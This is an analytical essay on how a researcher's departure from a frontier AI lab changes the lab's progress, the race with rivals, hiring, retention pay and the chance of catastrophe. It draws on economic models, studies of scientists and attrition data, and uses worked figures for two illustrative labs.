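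After the deaths, the coauthors' output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The fall was gradual and took three or four years to become statistically significant. The measure of output gives more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

Interrupted projects can't explain most of the loss, since on average the pairs had last published together about nine years before the death. Close collaborators didn't lose significantly more than casual ones, and neither did coauthors of scientists with good connections to the main funding agency. The loss was larger for coauthors who worked on similar topics, and for those whose dead colleague had been heavily cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

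The average star had 47 coauthors, so these losses add up to the output of two to four people, on top of the star's own work. A comparable effect would be much bigger for someone who directs a large group. If 300 people at Lab A each became 5% less productive without the research leader, the lab would lose the equivalent of 15 ordinary researchers, or about 1.1 days of progress a year before any replacement. (Again, these figures are illustrative.)

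Losing a less famous colleague can also do lasting damage. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used tax and patent records of all US patent inventors from 1996 to 2012 to identify 4,714 who died prematurely, and measured how their co-inventors' careers changed relative to those of other inventors. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors were earning 4% less, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15%.

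Jaravel and colleagues found that the effect came from close-knit teams, whose members become more valuable to each other as they work together. They ruled out disruption to the firm as the main cause. An equally talented successor arrives without experience of working with the team, so restoring 80% of the work after three months may be optimistic for a close-knit team at Lab A.

A field can nevertheless recover from the death of its leading figure even if that person's collaborators do not. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the research areas in which 452 eminent life scientists were working when they died with similar areas whose leading scientists survived. The number of papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase fully offset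 the decline.

The newcomers' papers were also unusually good, and the number in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and drew on different earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues think the newcomers had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive. A lab's research leader might likewise be discouraging colleagues from pursuing ideas that they would pursue if the leader left, in which case the estimate of 1.1 days is too high.

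These results apply only partly to AI labs. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying theirs to "big science", where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work. Frontier AI is much closer to that than most of medicine. An outsider with a better idea can't simply start training frontier models, so newcomers would probably have to come from inside the lab or from one of its few competitors.

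On the other hand, a company can move people and chips to a new project within days, while a medical researcher may have to wait years for the next grant. Researchers who resign can also hand over their work and answer questions afterwards. Both differences suggest that a resignation does less damage than a death, at least if the researcher doesn't go on to help a competitor.

If the breakthrough is two years away, newcomers who take five years to make up the loss will be too late to help, but much of the slow decline among collaborators will also come too late to affect it. In the first year, the lab mostly loses the researcher's own work and the time colleagues spend reorganising. The studies of scientists provide little evidence about either.

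### Who takes the job instead

The replacement figure of 80% depends on what limits the lab's hiring. If Lab A has money for only 2,000 researchers and plenty of good applicants, a refused offer goes to the next person on the list. If it would hire every good researcher it could find, a refusal leaves it with one fewer researcher.

Most labour markets are somewhere in between. One more person willing to do a job pushes pay down slightly, so employers hire slightly more people and some existing workers go elsewhere. In the standard model, each extra person raises total employment by D/(D + S), where D measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to pay and S measures how strongly the supply of workers responds to it. If, for example, D is 1 and S is 0.25, the increase is 0.8.

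S is probably low for experienced frontier researchers in the short run, because training them takes years. Estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that labs have been doubling or tripling their staff every year. That looks more like hiring everyone good enough than filling a fixed number of posts, so when someone with rare skills leaves, a successor may not restore most of their work.

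Some people who worry about AI risk argue that if they turn down a safety job, it will go to someone less skilled and less concerned about safety. Some extend this argument to capabilities jobs, because they think the work will happen anyway and it's better if the person doing it would object to a reckless decision.

A researcher can consistently be more replaceable in the harm their work does than in the good, because a successor could easily match their technical work without sharing their concerns. The researcher should therefore estimate separately how much of each a successor would replace. In the example, the successor might restore 80% of the coding but only 20% of the willingness to object.

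The argument is probably stronger for capabilities jobs than for safety jobs. Most people who apply for safety jobs chose the field because they are concerned, so the runner-up is likely to be concerned too. The runner-up for a capabilities job could hold almost any view. However, a safety-minded person who takes that job is one of 1,900 capabilities staff, and may have little chance to influence anything important. If they are better at the job than the runner-up, they also speed up the lab.

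For safety jobs, the bigger worry is that there may be no good runner-up. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, a columnist's rough estimate that suggests a total in the hundreds. Few of them will have the right expertise for any given vacancy, and anyone who moves from another safety team to fill it leaves a gap there. Small teams also depend more on what their members have learned by working together.

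As an illustration, suppose one of Lab A's 100 safety researchers leaves, the post stays empty for nine months, and the successor then restores half of the work. With the same weight of 0.4 for labour, the lab loses 0.35% of a year's safety progress, or about 1.3 days. As a share of the year's work, that is about 44 times the 0.03 of a day for an ordinary capabilities researcher. But a day of safety progress isn't worth the same as a day of capabilities progress, and its value depends on how much it reduces the conditional risk.

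The lab's managers also decide whether to refill the post. If they give the money to a capabilities team instead, the lab loses the safety researcher's whole contribution and develops capabilities slightly faster. But if the lab has a fixed budget for safety staff and dozens of strong applicants for each opening, its safety researchers may be easier to replace than its best engineers. A researcher could judge this better from the number of qualified applicants who narrowly missed the last safety job than from the size of the safety team.

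## How the race responds to one lab's strength and caution

When Lab A gains or loses a researcher, Lab B may speed up or slow down. Lab A may also react to better safety work by moving faster. Economists and philosophers have built several models of these reactions, but the players are whole labs or states, so applying the results to a single researcher is an inference. All figures for Labs A and B remain illustrative.

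### Why a close race is more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams that each have a fixed capability and choose a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an e of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity corresponds to the winner's advantage W, so it is 0.7 in the running example.

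Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore gains by cutting safety whenever es is greater than Δ. The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

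Suppose that full safety would delay a lab by a year. A leader six months ahead then chooses a safety level of 0.5/0.7, or 71%, which leaves a 29% chance of disaster. With a three-month lead, the safety level falls to 36%, and with a one-month lead, to 12%. Labs that are exactly level take no precautions. That result is too extreme to be a forecast, partly because the model treats total defeat as the worst outcome for a lab. A lab whose managers feared extinction more than defeat would be more careful.

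When an ordinary researcher leaves, it slows their lab by about 0.03 days. This raises the chance of disaster by about 0.012 percentage points if the lab is leading, because its lead shrinks, and lowers it by the same amount if the lab is trailing. Labs A and B are level, so losing someone from either would open a tiny gap and make the race very slightly safer.

Lower enmity also makes the race safer. Bova and colleagues consider having every firm pledge to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, which would leave less to compete for. If firms pledged half, enmity could fall from 0.7 to about 0.44, depending on how much they value the donations. A leader three months ahead would then choose a safety level of 57% instead of 36%.

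The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's progress. If two teams' capabilities can differ by up to six months, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 64% chance of disaster when neither team knows how capable anyone is, and 76% when each knows both teams' capabilities. Adding a third team raises these figures to 76% and 82%.

### Whether extra resources buy speed or safety

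In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to build AGI first but has less left for safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the conditional risk.

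The number of firms also determines whether they can expect to gain from AGI. Above a critical number, the expected value turns negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources can also make AGI safer when it arrives, because firms put some of them into safety, but when there are more firms than that, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

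If a researcher counts as one 2,000th of a lab's resources, adding one to every lab would bring the breakthrough slightly forward. With few labs, it would also slightly reduce the conditional risk, so researchers who left the industry would delay the breakthrough but make it slightly more dangerous. Above the critical number of labs, leaving would both delay the breakthrough and make it safer. It is hard to tell whether today's industry is above that number, but a chief executive who would rather nobody built AGI, and builds it because others will, is describing an industry that is.

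Each firm chooses how to divide its resources, so it can also respond to a new safety researcher by shifting money toward speed. A real lab can do this by assigning all of its next ten recruits to capabilities, even though it can't turn an interpretability specialist into a chip engineer.

An earlier paper, *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), used a different model of dangerous technology and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about whether crowding makes a race more dangerous. In that model, the trouble starts when a second competitor appears, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. All the players settle on the same level of activity, and the most reckless one determines which levels are stable. If AI labs behaved like this, strengthening a careful lab would do little to slow the race while a reckless one remained in it.

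### When rivals hold back

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow development without government intervention.

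In the model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability rises.

Whether racing or restraint is stable depends on how the hazard compares with the extra profit from racing. Under restraint, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. If the hazard is low, each firm prefers a race to lasting restraint, so restraint breaks down. If it is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing isn't stable. Between these levels, both are stable, and the outcome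 depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

In one example, the boundaries between these cases are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. Faster safety research would lower both boundaries, to 0.4 and 0.8 if it advanced at 60% of the firms' top speed rather than 50%. A constant hazard of 0.9 would then be enough to rule out permanent racing.

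This suggests that a safety researcher whose results help every lab could both reduce the danger directly and make restraint easier to sustain. One person shifts the boundaries very little, so the effect on restraint matters only if the industry is already close to one of them.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until release can speed up and build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowledge of capabilities made racing worse, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to each other. Real labs watch each other for years, so the newer model seems closer to reality on this point.

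The models also differ on how the gap between labs affects the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can be more cautious when its rival is far behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader is less willing to wait when the follower is slow, because the follower would take too long to catch up. If a researcher left a trailing lab, the danger would therefore fall in the first model and might rise in the second.

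*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion than either, that both sides race however large the risk of catastrophe. It assumes that the winner takes everything and that a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, so the risk cancels out of each side's calculation. The conclusion is much less convincing if the loser keeps 30% of the prize, as in the running example, because the loser then has something to protect.

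Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that some firms may wait for a rival to deploy a risky system first so that they can learn from the results. Competition can therefore make firms deploy either earlier or later than would maximise their combined profit.

### How much of a safety gain racing cancels

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the incentive to race. In its model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrative.

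A lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. When three labs race, each requires a reduction of at least 0.083 to delay by a month. Of this, 0.0025 compensates the lab for getting its money later, 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.075 compensates for losing ground to its rivals. If one rule bound all three labs, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. The labs would then take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

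Competition plays a large part in Gan's model partly because of how he set it up. He assumed that the labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then calculated how strong competition must be to explain that share. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the reduction a racing lab wants falls from 0.083 to 0.017.

Gan also tested what happens when safety research becomes more productive. With the extra safety knowledge, further delay reduces the danger by less, so the labs speed up and lose part of the safety gain.

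| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at the old pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe after labs adjust | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

In the last row, the labs have reached the most they can spend on capability research. Without that limit, they might lose more of the gain. If safety research instead becomes a quarter less productive, the chance of catastrophe would rise to 86% if the labs kept their old pace, but they speed up here too, and it reaches 89%. So it would be a mistake to assume that labs slow down to compensate when they lose safety staff.

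In an earlier example, a technique that only Lab A used cut the overall risk by one percentage point. If faster racing cancelled 30% of that, 0.7 points would remain. One researcher's contribution would probably lose less than 30%. A 10% rise in the productivity of safety research lowers the benefit of waiting by only about 2% at the racing pace, so a very small rise would hardly change the labs' speed.

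By Gan's figures, losing a safety researcher changes the chance of catastrophe much more than losing a capability researcher. A month of safety research reduces the later hazard by about 8%. Losing 1.3 days of it at one of the three labs, the earlier estimate for a departing safety researcher, would raise the chance of catastrophe by roughly 0.04 percentage points. Losing 0.03 of a day of capability progress at one lab would lower it by less than 0.001 points. The comparison assumes that the departing researcher's safety work is about as useful as their colleagues'. It also depends heavily on Gan's assumptions about danger, but the gap would remain even if those assumptions contained quite big errors.

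In Gan's model of three labs, rivals slow down when one lab does, contrary to the worry that they would speed up. When one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, but that drop is only 27% of what a rule for all three labs would achieve.

Smaller changes can have the opposite effect. If one of N evenly matched labs slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, and speed up if it is less. With two labs, the threshold is zero, so Lab B would slow down slightly if Lab A did. With three labs it is 3, which is the value in Gan's main case, so the rivals there don't react. With four it is 8. UChicago Harris reports a more optimistic result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which rivals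 should slow down if one firm credibly commits to doing so.

The commitments AI companies have actually made so far do not limit how fast they develop AI. In late September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for safety controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence of how well these work over the long term.

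### The effect on who wins

A departure also changes who is likely to win. In the appendix to their paper, Roussel and colleagues give a formula for the leader's chance of winning:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the lead, σ measures how uncertain the outcome is, and P is the chance of winning. The odds of winning, P/(1 − P), are exp(Δ/σ). If the lead grows by a small amount δ, the odds grow by a fraction of about δ/σ, and P rises by about P(1 − P)δ/σ.

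Labs A and B are level, so P is 0.5 and P(1 − P) is 0.25. If σ is six months, or about 183 days, then 0.03 of a day changes Lab A's chance of winning by 0.25 × 0.03/183, which is about 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 24,000. The effect is smaller when one lab is far ahead, because the result is already fairly certain.

| Lab A's lead | Lab A's chance of winning | Effect of 0.03 of a day (percentage points) |
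|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.004 |
| 6 months | 73% | 0.003 |
| 12 months | 88% | 0.002 |
| 24 months | 98% | 0.0003 |

The effects are the same if Lab A is behind by these amounts. The research leader's departure would cause a delay of about 1.1 days, which changes the chance of winning by 0.15 points when the labs are level.

The earlier estimate of 1 in 12,500 assumed that the labs would finish within six months of each other. With a σ of six months, there is slightly more than a 50% chance that they finish more than six months apart, so a small head start decides fewer races. Gan uses the same kind of formula with a value equivalent to a σ of about 13 months, which would halve the effect again. But his formula gives the chance of winning the commercial prize, which may not go to the lab that finishes first.

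If a win by Lab A were five percentage points less likely to end in catastrophe than a win by Lab B, an ordinary researcher who shifts Lab A's chance of winning by 0.004 points would change the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.0002 points, or about two in a million. The change is much larger, 0.012 points, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the researcher affects how carefully the labs race. Staying only to help the more careful lab win therefore has very little effect unless the labs differ enormously in safety.

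### An experiment on falling behind

In these models, labs calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play such a race for points. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act as a company developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points but then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%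 depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The preregistered predictions failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those with 60%, and players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Falling behind mattered too, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. In a simpler analysis that did not account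 for the previous moves, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything, perhaps partly because choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead.

The game also differs from an AI race in that a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a rival. The players were strangers in a short online game, with no boards, regulators or safety teams to restrain them.

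### Departures that weaken a lab

If falling behind makes labs reckless, leaving a lab might make it more dangerous by weakening it. For an ordinary researcher, the effect would be tiny. The game lasted about nine rounds on average, so if the breakthrough is two years away, one step corresponds to nearly three months. The 0.03 of a day lost when an ordinary researcher leaves is about 1/2,700 of a step, and the 1.1 days lost when the research leader leaves is about 1/74. Even if half of Lab A's researchers left at once, it would lose 24% of a year's progress, or only about one step.

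Managers may react to how a departure looks as well as to the work the lab loses. If a well-known research leader resigns, investors and colleagues may decide that the lab is losing, even if it is only a day behind where it would have been. The experiment gives no direct evidence about this, because its players could see their exact positions. But its strongest result suggests that a lab is more likely to cut corners when it sees a rival doing so than when it falls slightly behind.

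Someone at a trailing lab could still argue for staying because the lab would take more risks to catch up if they left. This argument is stronger the more willing the lab is to sacrifice safety, so staff at the most reckless lab would have the strongest reason to stay. It also leaves out the possibility that the leading lab will cut its own precautions as the trailing lab gets closer.

A researcher at the lab has better evidence than the experiment offers. They can check whether, the last time a rival released a better model, their managers shortened safety testing, moved computing power away from safety teams or kept to the original schedule.

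## What moves when a researcher moves

The estimates so far count only what Lab A loses when someone leaves. If that person joins Lab B, Lab B gains time too. Suppose it gains as much as Lab A loses. An ordinary researcher then shifts the lead by 0.06 days rather than 0.03, and Lab A's chance of winning falls by about 0.008 percentage points. For the research leader, the figures are 2.2 days and 0.3 points. All figures for the two labs are still illustrative. The person may also know things that Lab B doesn't, and that could matter much more than their work.

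### What a lab will pay to keep someone

Pakes and Nitzan (1982), in *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel*, modeled how an employer should pay a scientist who could take a discovery to a competitor. The scientist gets a flat wage at the start of a project and, if they stay, a bonus at the end. By then the scientist knows the results as well as the employer does and could join a rival or found one. Scientists in the model care only about money, so a bonus that matches the outside offer is enough to keep them.

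The employer gains by matching the offer whenever it would lose more from the defection than the scientist would gain, which is usually the case. Two firms with the same invention push each other's prices down, and a newcomer has set-up costs, so together they earn less than the employer would have earned alone. The employer can therefore outbid the rival and still be better off than if the scientist left. The bonus may even cost the employer nothing on average, because a scientist who expects it will accept a lower starting wage.

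A winner-take-all race should make these bonuses much larger. Suppose that winning is worth $100 billion and losing is worth 1 − W times as much. Each percentage point added to a lab's chance of winning is then worth W × $1 billion to that lab. The table shows what Lab B would gain by hiring each person from Lab A, which is also what Lab A would lose.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Ordinary researcher | Research leader |
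|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.8 million | $30 million |
| 0.4 | $3.3 million | $120 million |
| 0.7 | $5.7 million | $210 million |
| 1 | $8.2 million | $300 million |

At the example's W of 0.7, the research leader is worth $210 million to either lab, close to the $250 million Meta reportedly offered one researcher. The prize is made up, so the match is partly luck. Still, a company could make an offer of that size without believing one person will deliver the breakthrough.

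If there are only two labs, a research leader who moves from Lab A to Lab B raises Lab B's chance of winning by as much as they lower Lab A's, so the labs' joint winnings stay the same. But moving also has drawbacks, such as breaking up a team, so the two labs together do better if the leader stays. Lab A should therefore always be able to outbid Lab B and keep its research leader.

Real research leaders leave quite often, and one reason is that there are more than two labs. Suppose a leader's move would lower Lab A's chance of winning by 0.2 points and raise Lab B's by 0.3, with the other 0.1 coming from a third lab. Lab A would pay up to $140 million to keep the leader and Lab B would pay up to $210 million to hire them, so the leader moves. Pakes and Nitzan made a similar argument to explain why scientists in the semiconductor industry so often left to start competitors.

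A retention bonus keeps people only if they lose it by leaving. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI has paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees' stock options vest sooner. Faster vesting probably helps more with recruiting than with retention, since people keep what has already vested. Staff also have less reason to stay once a stock-market listing lets them sell their shares. Palazzolo raised the possibility of such departures in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* when Anthropic's shares began trading.

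A researcher who leaves on principle doesn't fit this model. Suppose the research leader wants to move to a government institute that pays $200,000 a year. No rival gains, so Lab A loses only 1.1 days, or 0.15 points, and would pay up to $105 million to prevent the move. If $20 million would overcome the leader's objections, the leader stays. If no amount would, Lab A can keep the leader only by changing whatever the leader objects to.

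Most staff will never see offers like these. Pakes and Nitzan remark that usually only one or two people on a project learn much that a rival would want. Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it depends heavily on its co-founders, senior managers and key technical employees. The share of junior staff in Anthropic's technical departments has fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025, as AI agents have taken on more work, so the average person who leaves now probably knows more than before.

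### Knowledge carried between labs

Competing firms often set up close together, even though this makes it easy for staff to take what they know to a rival. Fosfuri and Rønde (2002), in *High-tech clusters, technology spillovers, and trade secret laws*, explain this with a model in which each innovation builds on earlier ones and firms learn from each other by hiring, so a firm that loses a secret this year may gain one the next. Being close together is most attractive when technology advances fast, when firms don't compete too fiercely for customers, and when each has a middling chance of innovating. Hiring a rival's staff teaches a firm little if it almost always innovates by itself or if the rival almost never does.

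Technology at the frontier labs is advancing fast, but how fiercely the labs compete depends on W. While several companies can make money from similar models, they may all benefit from gaining each other's secrets through hiring. If W is close to 1, a single secret could decide the race, and a lab that lost it could not make up for the loss by learning something from a rival later. Labs should therefore become more protective of their secrets as a breakthrough approaches.

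*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers. The rules may have backfired, because some researchers had joined the lab to publish.

A researcher's knowledge can matter far more than their labour. Suppose a researcher moves from Lab A to Lab B and brings a training method that saves Lab B three weeks. Lab A still has the method, but its lead shrinks by three weeks and its chance of winning falls by 2.9 percentage points. That is 700 times the effect of losing an ordinary researcher's work. If a win by Lab B is five percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe than a win by Lab A, the overall risk of catastrophe rises by 0.14 points.

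But the same researcher might also bring the safety technique from the earlier example, which lowers the overall risk by about one point, seven times as much as the training method raises it. Few people know anything worth three weeks of progress to a lab, and a careless lab might ignore the safety technique. Even so, someone considering a move to a careless rival should think hardest about which parts of their knowledge the rival would use.

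In the extreme case, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, Gan finds that the labs would slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research added. Job moves are a poor substitute because they spread knowledge late and in pieces, so whoever discovers something still gets a head start.

### Sorting by concern for safety

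Many researchers choose a lab partly because of what it stands for. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak model workers who care about their employer's mission, such as doctors committed to saving lives. In their model, a project's chance of success equals the worker's effort, which equals the bonus for success plus the value the worker personally places on success. If the worker has no good offers elsewhere, the best bonus for the employer is half the difference between the value it places on success and the value the worker places on it.

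For example, suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who values it at 0.3 gets a bonus of 0.15 and succeeds 45% of the time. A worker who doesn't care about it gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. The employer gets more from the committed worker for half the bonus, so a mismatched employer and worker can both do better by finding partners who share their aims. Besley and Ghatak prove that the only stable arrangement is for everybody to work for an employer who shares their mission.

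If workers have good offers elsewhere, as AI researchers do, the employer has to match those offers, and committed workers put in the same effort as others but accept a smaller bonus. This fits TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, which reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was unwilling to match Meta's enormous salaries, yet his company kept more of its staff.

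A cautious lab should therefore attract people who worry about safety, and be able to pay them less. It could spend the savings on chips or more staff. Some of the people it attracts will also be excellent capabilities researchers, so this sorting might make the cautious lab faster as well as safer.

A careless lab gets more dangerous when its safety researchers leave. Suppose Labs A and B each have 100 safety researchers, and 50 of Lab B's move to the more cautious Lab A. Using the earlier weight of 0.4 for labour, Lab A's safety progress rises by 18% and Lab B's falls by 24%. Lab B loses more than Lab A gains because each extra person adds less to a large team than to a small one. If the labs are equally likely to win, the move makes the expected result worse. It improves the expected result only if Lab A's chance of winning is above about 58%, or about 54% if safety researchers are 50%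 more productive at Lab A than at Lab B.

The remaining 50 also have fewer allies when they object. If Lab B is likely to win, a worried researcher may be most useful at the lab they like least, provided it lets them do any safety work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a similar pattern at OpenAI, where safety-minded people have mostly left for Anthropic or new ventures. What they discover elsewhere may have little direct effect on OpenAI's models.

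Sorting also depends on the mission staying the same. Besley and Ghatak warn that people lose motivation when an organisation drifts from the purpose they joined for, and they suggest trustees as one safeguard. Anthropic has such a body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the founders and employees together can overrule it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public.

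None of these economists had AI labs in mind, and models of the market for AI talent seem scarce. The models of AI races in the previous section cover how labs divide their resources or how carefully they proceed, but not how researchers choose between employers. The figures for sorting are therefore only a guess at what a model of the AI talent market would show.

### Where researchers have been going

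The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It compiled the data in August 2026 and left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind was hiring about two of these staff for each one who left, down from about twelve in 2023. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

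Anthropic's ratio of arrivals to departures is high partly because the company is growing fast. Zeki puts the annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. Combining each growth rate with the lab's ratio implies that about 7% of the people at Anthropic at the start of a year left during it, compared with about 21% at OpenAI. This estimate is rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025. The gap is still large, but smaller than the ratios of 22 and 5.7 suggest.

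An older analysis by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose database covers more than 650 million professionals, found similar results. According to TechRepublic, the firm followed people hired between 2021 and early 2023 and counted how many were still with the same employer two years later.

| Lab | Still there after two years | Implied departures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
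| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Anthropic and DeepMind were nearly equal, so most of DeepMind's trouble must be recent. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

Zeki found that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind is still growing, with about two recruits for each leaver. At that ratio, it would have gained more specialists in language and multimodal models than it lost, although Nolan reports a net loss of expertise in these areas because such specialists made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of recruits.

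People also tend to move in groups. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. A much larger move nearly happened in 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow their dismissed chief executive to Microsoft. A group keeps much of what its members have learned about working together, so losing five colleagues to the same rival could be worse for a lab than losing five people who haven't worked together to different rivals.

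These figures don't show why researchers moved. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) lists several motives besides money, including computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue a favoured approach. Some researchers want shares before a company goes public, or want to sell their skills before AI makes them less valuable. Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits come to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. So the flow towards Anthropic is weak evidence that researchers are sorting themselves by how much they care about safety.

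### What the law lets a researcher take

California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, voids almost all non-compete agreements, which bar employees from working for a competitor after they leave. A researcher there can usually resign and join a rival within days. English courts enforce such agreements if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had to wait six months or a year before joining a competitor.

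If a researcher spends a notice period or a paid wait at home, Lab A still loses their work, but Lab B gains it later. If the breakthrough is two years away, a six-month wait takes up a quarter of the time the researcher could have spent helping Lab B. Their knowledge also goes out of date. If Lab A's pace has doubled, they miss as much progress in those six months as Lab A used to make in a year.

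Stronger non-competes might not benefit labs. Motta and Rønde (2002) found that when the researcher's contribution is crucial, a non-compete reduces both effort and profits. The freedom to leave forces the firm to reward success, which gives the researcher a reason to work harder. When the firm's investment matters most, a non-compete is better, because the firm can invest without fearing that a researcher will take the results elsewhere. Frontier labs depend heavily on both people and chips, so either result could apply.

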